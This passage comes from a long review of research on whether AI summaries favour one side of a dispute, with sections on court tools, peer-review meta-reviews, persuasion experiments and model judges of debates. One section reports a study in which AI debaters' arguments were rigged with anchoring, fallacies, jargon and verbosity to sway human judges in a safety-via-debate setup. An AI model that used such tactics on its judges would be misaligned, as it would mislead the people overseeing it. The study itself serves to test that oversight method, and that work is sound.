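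The direction also depended on the topic. When neutral articles were about gender and diversity, 14% of the summaries leaned left and 3% leaned right. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. On Israel and the Middle East, summaries toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. An average over all topics would hide much of this variation. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* also found no single direction. In all four of its models, summaries that closely resembled both left- and right-wing coverage tended to be nearer to the right, while those that moderately resembled both tended to be nearer to the left.

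Each of these summaries had a single source article. Huang and colleagues tested models on combining left, center and right articles, which is closer to summarizing a dispute. They took the two names that appeared most often in each set of articles and its summary, and compared the sentiment toward them in the articles with the sentiment in the summary. None of the four prompts that asked for fairness changed the difference much.

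Like their other measures, this one can't show which side gained. Recording the direction of each change would make it a useful test of side bias. In the roof dispute, it could then show whether summaries consistently describe the roofer more favorably than the two statements do. A tester would still need to account for the merits of each side's case.

### Lost hedges

The evidence that models drop hedges is stronger. In medicine, "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) collected 9,184 statements from 1,200 clinical documents and labeled how certain each one was. gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarized the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. Without instructions to preserve uncertainty, the models turned about two in five of the statements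 into definite claims. With those instructions, the share fell to about a quarter in the summaries. The exact figures are uncertain because a rule-based program extracted the statements, and reviewers found it correct only 82% of the time.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found a similar problem in a study of 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for conclusions made broader by dropping a quantity such as "75% of patients," changing a result from past to present tense, or turning a finding into advice. In summaries of medical articles, the odds of such a conclusion were nearly five times as high for AI as for human experts. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broader conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. However, the Claude models' summaries of abstracts were not significantly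 broader than the originals, though the comparison with human experts didn't include Claude.

Even light editing can remove a hedge. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready." When asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and added a condition that the student hadn't written. This was an editing task, but there is even more reason to cut such a word from a summary, which has to save space.

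Dropping the hedges from both sides' arguments helps the side that used more of them. Suppose the owner's surveyor says the water "probably" came through the seams, while the roofer is certain it came through the duct. If the summary removes "probably," the owner's evidence seems stronger than it is, and the roofer gains nothing because he didn't hedge.

The style of a hedge may also matter. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges tended to become rarer, while formal ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If the same happens in summaries of legal disputes, a café owner's "I sort of think" could become a firm claim while a lawyer's "it appears that" stays. The videos had no opposing sides, so applying the finding to disputes is a guess.

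## What has been found in courts and peer review?

Judges already use AI summaries of opposing filings, but little published evidence shows whether they treat both parties equally. The closest legal experiments used finished court decisions and whole case files instead of opposing briefs. The evidence from peer review is more direct, because the summarizer has to combine conflicting reviews. In one study, the first review had more influence on a model's decisions than on human decisions.

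### What courts have tested

Six Los Angeles judges are testing Learned Hand, a tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that it can condense hundreds of pages of filings. The company says it tests the tool for bias and accuracy, but the news outlet CalMatters reports that it has not published any results. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, argues that an AI has an advantage over a human clerk because people can test it for bias, though he doesn't claim that the tool is unbiased. His argument is good only if somebody runs those tests and publishes the results.

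The court says it judges the tool by the standards it applies to human clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. It hasn't explained how it checks for neutrality. A spokesperson said the testing uses motions the court has already decided, although the contract also allows live cases. Decided motions would be ideal for measuring side bias because each comes with arguments from both sides and a known ruling. The court could run the briefs through the tool in both orders, compare each side's coverage, and check whether the summary supports the ruling. The CalMatters report doesn't mention any such test. In Riverside County, where seven attorneys have access to the tool, the court's chief executive said the main question for now is whether it helps staff.

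Neither court would say whether the parties know about the testing. Their policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a litigant may never learn that a summary left out the best argument in a brief. The American Arbitration Association, by contrast, shows its summaries to the parties.

Rodriguez's account of testing AI on the Texas voting-rights record is the most detailed that a judge has made public. The tool may have favored the side with more briefs, but the account shows that a prompt can also slant a summary. Only two or three of the first draft's 12 pages were relevant, so Rodriguez wrote a more specific prompt, asking only for findings of fact. Rodriguez requested examples of witnesses' confusion about the challenged law and "factual conclusions showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, but not the state's evidence in defense of the law.

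Rodriguez found the new draft impressive. Every example of evidence he quotes from it in *Judging AI* helps the plaintiffs, including two in which state officials struggled to define the law's terms. This was reasonable for his purpose, because he had already ruled and wanted to see whether the tool could find the facts the plaintiffs' legal theories required. But a judge who used the same prompt before ruling would get a summary of one side's case, however balanced the model was. Testing the model alone would not detect this, so courts should also check the prompts judges use.

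Rodriguez assessed whether the output was relevant, specific and accurate, but he didn't measure its balance or change the order of the filings. The tool linked its statements to the record, which helped his staff verify them and find more context. Such links help much less with finding omissions.

### Official guidance

Recent guidance for judges deals mostly with whether they may use AI summaries, and much less with how to check them. On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, issued guidelines that let its judges use approved AI tools to produce summaries and chronologies from case materials, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence and submissions. Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* describes the same rule in a lower court.

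Judges in New South Wales may not use generative AI to assess or analyze evidence before giving their reasons, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. In England and Wales, the Law Gazette reports, guidance for judges lists summarizing large bodies of text as a potential use of AI, provided they take care.

The Victorian rule is a good safeguard if judges follow it, because a judge who reads both briefs can notice what the summary left out. But the guidelines don't require anyone to check that a summary treats the parties equally. Judges who turn to summaries because of their workload may also be tempted to skim the originals. Even a judge who reads everything may start with the summary and read the briefs in light of it. Rodriguez warns that judges can become anchored to an AI's answer, and one of the Los Angeles judges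 who spoke anonymously to reporters had the same worry about AI drafts.

Official trials don't necessarily test summaries of the parties' arguments either. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) gave 22 judges access to nine AI assistants for 98 days and scored the assistants' answers to 90 prepared questions. The writing and translation assistants scored 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10, and the legal research assistants scored 7.8 to 9.0. But the court designed none of the nine to summarize the parties' submissions, so the scores don't show how well AI does that. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is only mildly reassuring because a judge might not notice the influence of a slanted summary.

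### Summaries written for different readers

A lawyer and a judge may want different summaries of the same case. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tested how the role given in a prompt changes what a model includes in a summary. They used 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half on criminal law and half on private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models, each wrote four summaries of every decision, 1,600 in total.

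The first prompt asked only for a summary. The second told the model to act as a judge with a duty to be impartial. In criminal cases, the third told it to act as a prosecutor who had to consider evidence both for and against the defendant, as Swiss law requires. The fourth told it to act as a defense attorney with a client in a similar situation, summarize the arguments that helped the client, give the supporting facts, and refute likely counterarguments. In private-law cases, the third and fourth prompts used the roles of attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent instead, with similar instructions to argue for a client.

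To score the summaries, a model first listed the relevant facts in each decision. Evaluator models then labeled each fact as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for one side, which was the defense in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private-law cases. They also marked whether each summary included the fact, in any wording. Cho and colleagues repeated the procedure for the court's legal reasoning. They then calculated an inclusion rate, which is the coverage of all the items regardless of side, and a favorability score:

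Favorability = inclusion rate of favorable items − inclusion rate of unfavorable items

Suppose a decision contains ten facts that help the defendant and ten that hurt him. If a summary includes six of the helpful facts and five of the harmful ones, its favorability is 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10.

Summaries written for attorneys included fewer of the facts than summaries written for a judge or for no particular reader. The instructions are a likely reason, because for the attorney summaries they asked for the facts that supported the client's arguments instead of the facts of the case. Lack of space wasn't the reason, since o1's defense summaries in criminal cases averaged 670 words, compared with 380 for its judge summaries. The amount of legal reasoning included didn't vary consistently by role.

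The table shows the favorability scores for criminal cases. A positive score means the summary favors the defense. Each cell gives two scores, one assigned by GPT-4o and one by a DeepSeek model. The last row is for summaries that legal experts wrote for a Swiss law blog.

| Summary written for | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No particular reader | 0.047 / 0.048 | −0.044 / −0.061 |
| Judge | 0.026 / 0.030 | −0.071 / −0.097 |
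| Prosecutor | 0.001 / 0.019 | −0.093 / −0.105 |
| Defense attorney | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.025 / −0.036 |
| Blog readers (by experts) | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.037 / −0.062 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models favored facts that helped their assigned side, but the table only weakly supports this. The defense summaries were slightly more favorable to the defense than the prosecutor summaries. But the defense summaries were less favorable to the defense than the summaries written for no particular reader, and they had the same averages as the experts' summaries. The clearest effect was in the reasoning, where the defense and prosecutor summaries differed by about 0.07. In private-law cases, the two attorneys' summaries differed by 0.025 or less, and the two evaluators disagreed about which attorney's summary favored the plaintiff more in its reasoning.

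The human evaluation showed a much stronger slant. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. They agreed moderately on criminal cases (kappa = 0.47) and only fairly on private-law cases (kappa = 0.28), and five criminal cases is a very small sample. Still, a gap of more than 80 percentage points is hard to reconcile with favorability scores that differ by a few hundredths.

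The likely explanation is that the automatic score counts only whether a fact appears, while people also notice how the summary presents it. The attorney prompts asked for rebuttals, and a summary has to mention a harmful fact to rebut it. "The defendant was near the scene, but so were 40 other people" counts as including an unfavorable fact, even though few readers would take it as a point against the defendant. If this explanation is right, the role changed how the summaries framed facts far more than which facts they included.

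### Instructions to be neutral

Cho and colleagues emphasize that selective patterns appeared even when the prompts asked for balance. But they didn't test the same role with and without that request, so they can't say how much difference it made. The nearest comparison is between the judge prompt, which mentions impartiality, and the prompt with no role. In criminal cases, the judge summaries were closer to zero than the no-role summaries on facts but further from zero on reasoning. Similarly, the prosecutor summaries had the most balanced selection of facts of any role, but the selection of reasoning least favorable to the defense.

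The judge prompt also asked for legal terminology and a particular structure of argument, so any difference could come from those instead. Zero is also not necessarily the right target for reasoning. The prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, and a court's reasons mostly support its own ruling, so a faithful summary may contain more reasoning against the defendant than in the defendant's favor. The experts' summaries also scored below zero, though closer to it than the judge summaries.

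The bigger limitation for side bias is that the models summarized court decisions, not opposing briefs. In a decision, the court has already settled which facts are established and which arguments fail. A model summarizing two briefs has to handle claims the court hasn't ruled on yet. The study therefore can't show whether a model working for a judge would favor the plaintiff or the defendant before the ruling.

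Cho and colleagues also suggest that models might infer a reader's role from earlier conversations and slant their summaries without any instruction, which they call *stakeholder drift bias*. The study contains no direct evidence for this, because every role in the experiment came from an explicit prompt. But it is plausible, and would be a serious problem for a lawyer who wants an honest account of the other side's case.

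### Omissions in long case files

A real lawsuit can fill dozens of documents, which gives a summarizer many more chances to leave something out. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier on 100 US civil rights cases. The case files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the longest were the length of several novels. The models' summaries were compared with summaries by legal experts, which take one to four hours each to write.

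The method uses a checklist of 26 items that experts consider important, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies the plaintiff wants. For each item, a model extracts the answers from the AI summary and the expert summary and compares them. A partly complete answer can earn half credit. Precision and recall are similar to accuracy and coverage, but they measure the AI summary against the expert summary instead of the source.

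Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points higher than recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it. The evidence for this is stronger than the scores alone indicate, because precision also falls when a model includes a true detail that the expert left out. Much of the third of Gemini's content that counted against its precision may therefore be extra detail rather than invention. Elaraby and Litman found the same imbalance in summaries of Canadian legal opinions.

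Summaries were especially likely to omit rare items, such as settlements and related cases, even though the prompt had defined every item on the checklist. Models failed to find some of the information, but they also left out a lot that they can evidently find. When Dou and colleagues had models go through the files in chunks and extract checklist answers directly, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' summaries. Part of the difference is probably because a list of answers can be longer than a summary.

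Longer files usually made the summaries worse. GPT-4.1 can process a million tokens at once, but its checklist score fell from 57.9 for the shortest cases to 47.3 for the longest. GPT-5's score instead rose from 52.6 to 55.4. Some open models' scores fell much further, partly because the longest files exceeded their input limits and Dou and colleagues had to cut text from the end of every document.

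These results don't measure side bias, because the scores aren't separated by party. But the method would be easy to adapt by giving each party its own checklist. The summaries leave out so much that even a moderate preference for one party could exclude several of the other's important points.

### How much the first review counts

In peer review, the summary is usually called a *meta-review*. At computer science conferences, a senior reviewer, the area chair, reads several reviews of a paper, explains where they agree and disagree, and recommends whether to accept it. The sides are the reviewers who favor the paper and those who oppose it. Reviewers often disagree. In the data analyzed in *When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), 42% of papers received both positive and negative comments on whether their methods were sound, and 65% received both on how much they advanced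 the field.

Since every reviewer gives a score and every paper gets a decision, researchers can estimate how much each review counts. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, did this with a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the decisions from the scores:

P(accept) = σ(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the first reviewer's score, *w*₁ is its weight, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If order doesn't matter and the reviews are equally informative, the weights should be about equal. In a sample of 50 machine learning papers, the first review's weight was about a third higher for GPT-4o (0.255) than for the human committees (0.193).

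The formula can't be quite what Chen and colleagues used. It would give a paper a 95% chance of acceptance if five reviewers each gave it a poor score of 3 and each review had a weight of 0.2. They also say they fitted the weights by least squares, which predicts a number directly. The weights make more sense as shares of an average score. With five reviewers, an equal share would be 0.20, so the human committees treated the reviews almost equally and GPT-4o did not.

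On that reading, the effect is modest. Suppose one reviewer gives a paper an 8 and the other four give it a 5. If the review listed first has a weight of 0.255 and the others share the rest equally, the weighted average is 5.77 when the 8 comes first and 5.56 when it comes last. That 0.21-point difference wouldn't change the result for most papers, but it could for borderline ones, where a meta-review matters most.

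The study also doesn't prove that order caused the difference, because the reviews always appeared in the same sequence. The first reviewers in this sample may have happened to write the kind of review that influences GPT-4o most. Comparing the model with human committees on the same papers helps, but the committees may also have considered the authors' replies, which the model wasn't given. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's attention to early text but didn't test this. A swap test would settle whether order matters, and it is easy to run here because reviewers normally write their first reviews independently. Chen and colleagues also report no margins of error, and 50 papers is a small sample for estimating up to five weights.

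A different method of writing the meta-review has the model extract the key points of each review, add the reviews one at a time, and check each new one for conflicts with the draft so far. If it finds a conflict, it reconsiders the draft, up to five times. In testing, this lowered the first review's weight from 0.255 to 0.221, which closed slightly more than half of the gap with the human committees.

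### The lone dissenter

A reviewer who is alone in spotting a fatal flaw should be able to outweigh three who missed it. Chen and colleagues report that models are too quick to follow the majority, but their measure doesn't show this well. They took the papers on which the model agreed with the majority of reviewers and calculated how often the majority matched the real decision. GPT-3.5 scored 0.125 and humans scored 1.00, but the humans had to score 1.00 because their own decisions were counted as the real ones. A model that always copied the majority would also score 1.00 if the majority always matched the real decision.

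In a more informative example, two reviewers praised a paper and a third questioned its experiments. With a simple prompt, the model's meta-review left out the central problem with the experiments and recommended acceptance. With the one-at-a-time method, the model examined the third reviewer's objections and recommended rejection, as the real area chair had done.

A summary that compromises between opposing views can also obscure a dissenting one. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI in research, that when reviewers fundamentally disagree, models often write a diluted compromise instead of taking a position they could defend. This is the weakness of the equal-space standard. If one reviewer has shown that the main experiment is invalid, "reviewers had mixed views of the experiments" is accurate but far too favorable to the paper.

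The method developed by Wang and colleagues tries to avoid this by giving more weight to better-supported opinions. A model splits the reviews into separate opinions and groups them by topic, such as novelty or soundness. When a topic has both positive and negative opinions, GPT-4o-mini rates each one from 1 to 5 on how specific, rational, well justified and academically plausible it is. The ratings become a support score between 0 and 1, which determines the opinion's weight:

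Support = average of (rating − 1) / 4

Weight = 1 if support is at least 0.5; otherwise σ(5 × (1 − *d*))

Here *d* is how far the opinion falls below 0.5, divided by the largest such shortfall on the same topic. The weakest opinion below that threshold on each topic therefore has a *d* of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The method then multiplies each weight by a score for the quality of the whole review, and gives the opinions and their final weights to the model that writes the meta-review.

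On 104 papers, two raters gave the method an average of 4.56 out of 5 for recognizing disagreement and 4.21 for resolving it, compared with 3.64 and 3.08 for the best of the earlier methods. Its output also shared more words with the real area chairs' meta-reviews than the strongest competing method's did, and this advantage was larger when reviewers disagreed more. The weights' contribution to these results is less certain. Giving every opinion equal weight lowered ROUGE-1 by 5.2 points in one test, but removing the weights and shuffling the opinions lowered it by only 1.3 points in another. Shuffling the opinions while keeping the weights lowered it by just 0.2 points in the second test, although a word-overlap score can't show whether the order favored any particular reviewer.

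Weighting by support suits a dispute like the one over the café roof, where the owner's surveyor provides evidence that would earn a high rating. But it can undervalue a correct opinion that is badly argued. Suppose a reviewer notices that a paper's test data had leaked into its training data, which would invalidate the results, but mentions this in one sentence without proof. GPT-4o-mini might rate the comment 3 for specificity, rationality and plausibility but 1 for justification. Its support is then 0.375, and if it is the weakest comment on the topic, its weight is 0.5. If the short review has a quality score of 0.6, the comment's final weight is 0.3. A detailed but mistaken compliment with four ratings of 4, in a review with a quality score of 0.9, has a final weight of 0.9, three times that of the comment about the fatal flaw.

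Small differences in ratings can also greatly change an opinion's weight. An opinion with four ratings of 3 has full weight, but its weight falls by half if one rating drops to 2 and the opinion is the weakest on its topic. GPT-4o-mini's support scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.7, so it will sometimes give full weight to an opinion that should get half, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underemphasize a minority opinion that identifies an important flaw. Their tests don't show how often this happens. The human ratings of support measured how well reviewers argued, not whether they were right, and the word-overlap scores rise with similarity to what area chairs wrote, even if the chairs had ignored a correct dissenter. A better test would use papers with a known error that only one reviewer had caught. Researchers could give the model a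 detailed version of that reviewer's objection and then a one-sentence version, and check whether the meta-review mentions the error in both cases.

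## How much do slant and order sway whoever decides?

A slanted summary does harm only if it changes what its reader decides. In experiments, one-sided AI summaries shifted people's opinions by a small to moderate amount, most of all when people read them before the sources. The order of the arguments also sways people and models, though not always toward the same speaker. A decision-maker's own bias can therefore add to a summarizer's bias or offset it.

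### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About 1,600 people also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summaries from those results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

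This is an extreme form of inclusion bias, because the summary left out one side entirely. The control group could read everything it contained in the results themselves, so the summary could change opinions only through selection and emphasis. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people on six-point scales, compared with no summary. A positive number means a more favorable view of the food or practice.

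| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

(The policy question asked about support for restrictions, so Xu and colleagues presumably reversed its scores.)

The difference between the two columns is the cleanest measure of slant, because both groups were shown a summary. For attitudes it is 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation, which is a lot for 100 words. Summaries of the benefits had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. But when Xu and colleagues directly compared the sizes of the two summaries' effects, they found no significant difference for any outcome, so the results don't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

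Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.26 points when it covered harms and 0.15 points when it covered benefits. Only the increase for harms was significant on its own, and placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. The averages imply that a summary of the harms lowered attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, so a less prominent position probably weakens a slanted summary's effect without eliminating it.

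Summaries of the benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI and on those who knew little about the issue, as judges in technical disputes often do. But the participants had no duty to weigh both sides and couldn't click on the results. They also answered right after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

A text can sway people without leaving out a side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss the US defense budget with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favor cuts, one to favor increases and one neutrally. People's budget preferences moved in the direction of the framing, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favored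 increases. Some of them ended up further from the chatbot's position than they started.

A conversation of at least six exchanges is a stronger treatment than a paragraph at the top of a brief, so we can infer little about summaries from the size of this effect. Wise and colleagues also lost 178 of their 514 recruits to dropouts and technical problems, and those who stayed may have been easier or harder to persuade. But the resistance matters when measuring slant, because readers with different values can shift in opposite directions, and an average over all readers can hide this.

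### Readers who also see the sources

The natural safeguard is to let readers check the summary against the originals. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 278 people and four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

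Each summary came in a positive and a negative version that covered the same features. The reviews were real ones from Amazon, either four favorable or four unfavorable, so the two sets didn't always discuss the same features. Every participant saw all four combinations, two in which the summary and reviews agreed and two in which they conflicted. On average, the summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction and purchase intentions 0.61 points. The regression results imply large differences by order and tone:

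| Shift in attitude toward the summary | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Purchase intentions followed the same pattern. Part of the difference between negative and positive summaries may come from the scale. The seller's description had probably already given people a good opinion of the product, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. The effect of order is harder to explain this way, because the reviews moved people about equally whether they came first or second.

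When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided with the reviews, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. Conflict increased the average effect of the reviews on attitudes by 0.67 points, but the effect of the summary by only 0.08. In these cases, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 23% after the reviews.

They also conclude that people's final judgments follow whichever source comes first, which goes further than their evidence. They tested the change in rating right after each source, not the final rating, and the reviews were no less influential when they came second. A better reading is that a summary has the most influence on people who have little else to go on, and much less on people who have already read the sources.

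This supports the rule in Victoria that judges must still read the submissions, and it suggests they should read them before the summary. But the experiment made checking unusually easy. Four short reviews take a minute or two to read, unlike two long briefs, and a summary that calls a popular camera a disappointment is plainly wrong. A judge who read the café owner's statement would learn about the surveyor, but might not notice that a summary had slightly weakened what the surveyor said.

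People also seem to underestimate how much a summary affects them. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since a text can change someone's mind without seeming helpful.

Checking can even strengthen a mistaken belief. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers assessed GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After doing their own research online, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Some trust was reasonable because they knew the model was usually right, but good research should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers. The same could happen to a judge who reads the briefs in light of a summary.

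### People judging AI debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about four detective stories with known solutions, a task closer to a trial than forming an opinion about raw milk. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each described the events, made its case and then gave a rebuttal. Each participant read one debate, but not the story behind it, and could earn a small bonus for choosing the right side.

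The researchers had changed how one side presented its case in 64 of the 68 debates. They used anchoring on facts stated early, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon and verbosity, all known to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. They altered the side accusing the culprit in some debates and its opponent in others, so the truth of the accusation couldn't explain an effect on verdicts.

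The alterations shifted verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker won 67% of the verdicts when its own case was altered and 50% when its opponent's was. The effect is half of that 17-point gap, not a gain over unaltered debates. The first speaker won 71% of the unaltered debates, so altering its case brought no visible gain. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, and their result could be off by ten points in either direction, so the comparison between the two altered groups is more reliable.

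Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, followed by anchoring at 9.2, jargon at 7.2 and fallacies at 7.1. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. With about 75 people judging each type, the study was too small to rank them. The verbose versions also contained an additional supporting reason, so their effect may not come from style alone.

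Liu and colleagues first showed every version of the debates to six language models. They kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict toward the altered side and moved none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore reflect only alterations that had already swayed at least one model. Clumsier alterations would presumably have less effect, while an AI trained to win debates might find more effective ones.

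Noticing the alteration may help people resist it. The 30% of participants who correctly named the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants gave their verdict before trying to name the altered side, and someone who has just rejected a side is more likely to call it biased.

Speaking order had a larger effect than presentation. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Going first seems to have mattered far more than being right, since people chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong. In the unaltered debates, participants were right 75% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

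There are good reasons to treat this result with caution. Order wasn't one of the preregistered hypotheses, and the researchers never reversed it within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that this balance rules out confounding, but four stories are too few to do that. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the accusing side spoke first. They also calculated their very low p-value as if the 369 verdicts were independent evidence about order, when the comparison is between two stories and two others.

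In the unaltered debates, the six screening models chose the correct side in 5 of 12 verdicts when that side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This is a weak check, but the stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first weren't obviously easier, at least for models. Generating the same four debates again with the other side opening would settle the question.

### Models as judges

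Early chatbots tended to favor the side that spoke last. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) gave GPT-3.5 written debates from the website debate.org. They balanced the sample so that each side spoke first equally often and won the site's vote equally often. With the sides labeled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the side in favor of the motion 61% of the time when that side spoke last, and 33% when its opponent did. But when the sides were labeled 1 and −1, the model usually picked −1, whichever side spoke last. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the study is now useful mainly as a warning that an arbitrary label can distort a test of order.

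In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in a newer judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In sequential debates, where the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings.

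Order may not be the whole explanation. Before each sequential debate, one model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and it often abandoned its own view for that judge's. The actual judge did not have this persona, and it chose the same side of a question in 86% of the sequential debates, regardless of who was arguing. If the model that chose its side usually spoke first, the second speaker would often have been left with the side the judge preferred anyway.

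The most extensive evidence on newer models comes from an Irish study, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). It used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from Ireland, the United States, and England and Wales. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. The judges were 20 set-ups of these and other models, mostly from 2025. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side.

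To test order, the researchers reran the trials that paired the strongest advocate with the weakest, with the two parties reversed. Depending on the judge, this changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The table shows seven of the 20 set-ups. The last column roughly measures stability by how often the model gave its usual verdict on a case when it saw no arguments.

| Judge | Winner changed | First party won | Usual verdict |
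|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 11% | 51% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 53% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18% | 44% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23% | 41% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 31% | 58% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% |

In the full results table, seven set-ups had a significant preference for one position, five for the second party and two for the first. The paper's text includes an eighth, a Gemini model, but its preference is not significant in the table. A judge can also be unreliable without favoring either position. GPT-5 Nano changed its verdict in 58% of trials but chose the first party about half the time.

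Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affects nearly all the models beyond the ordinary randomness of their answers, but this isn't clear for the steadiest models. GPT-5.1 gives its usual verdict 89% of the time, so two runs of the same case would disagree 11% to 20% of the time, depending on whether a few cases cause most of the variation. Its verdict changed in 14% of trials when the order changed, which is within that range. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 97% consistency implies disagreement in 3% to 6% of cases, far below the 18% that changed with the order. Even this comparison is rough, because a model's verdicts may vary more when both arguments are good. Running the same prompts twice in the same order would give a proper baseline.

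The outcome also depended on the advocate. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won an average of 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases can't explain this. The stronger advocates may have found better legal points or just written more persuasively. When Suttle and Lillis gave advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, the gap between strong and weak advocates barely changed. When two copies of the same advocate competed and only one had the summary, that copy won more often in all eight tests, but usually by a small margin. Content evidently matters somewhat, but much of the stronger models' advantage probably comes from how they write.

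A summarizer could therefore sway a model judge by restating one party's case more skillfully than the other's, even if it covers both equally. Whether a human judge would be harder to sway is unknown. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that finding out would require experiments on judges themselves.

### Why the first speaker wins in some settings and the last in others

The two positions have different advantages. The first speaker describes the situation to someone who knows nothing about it. In the detective debates, participants hadn't read the story, so the opening speech gave them their first picture of what had happened, and they could fit later facts into it even when those facts supported the other side. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it may also explain why the AI summaries of products had so much more influence when people read them before the reviews.

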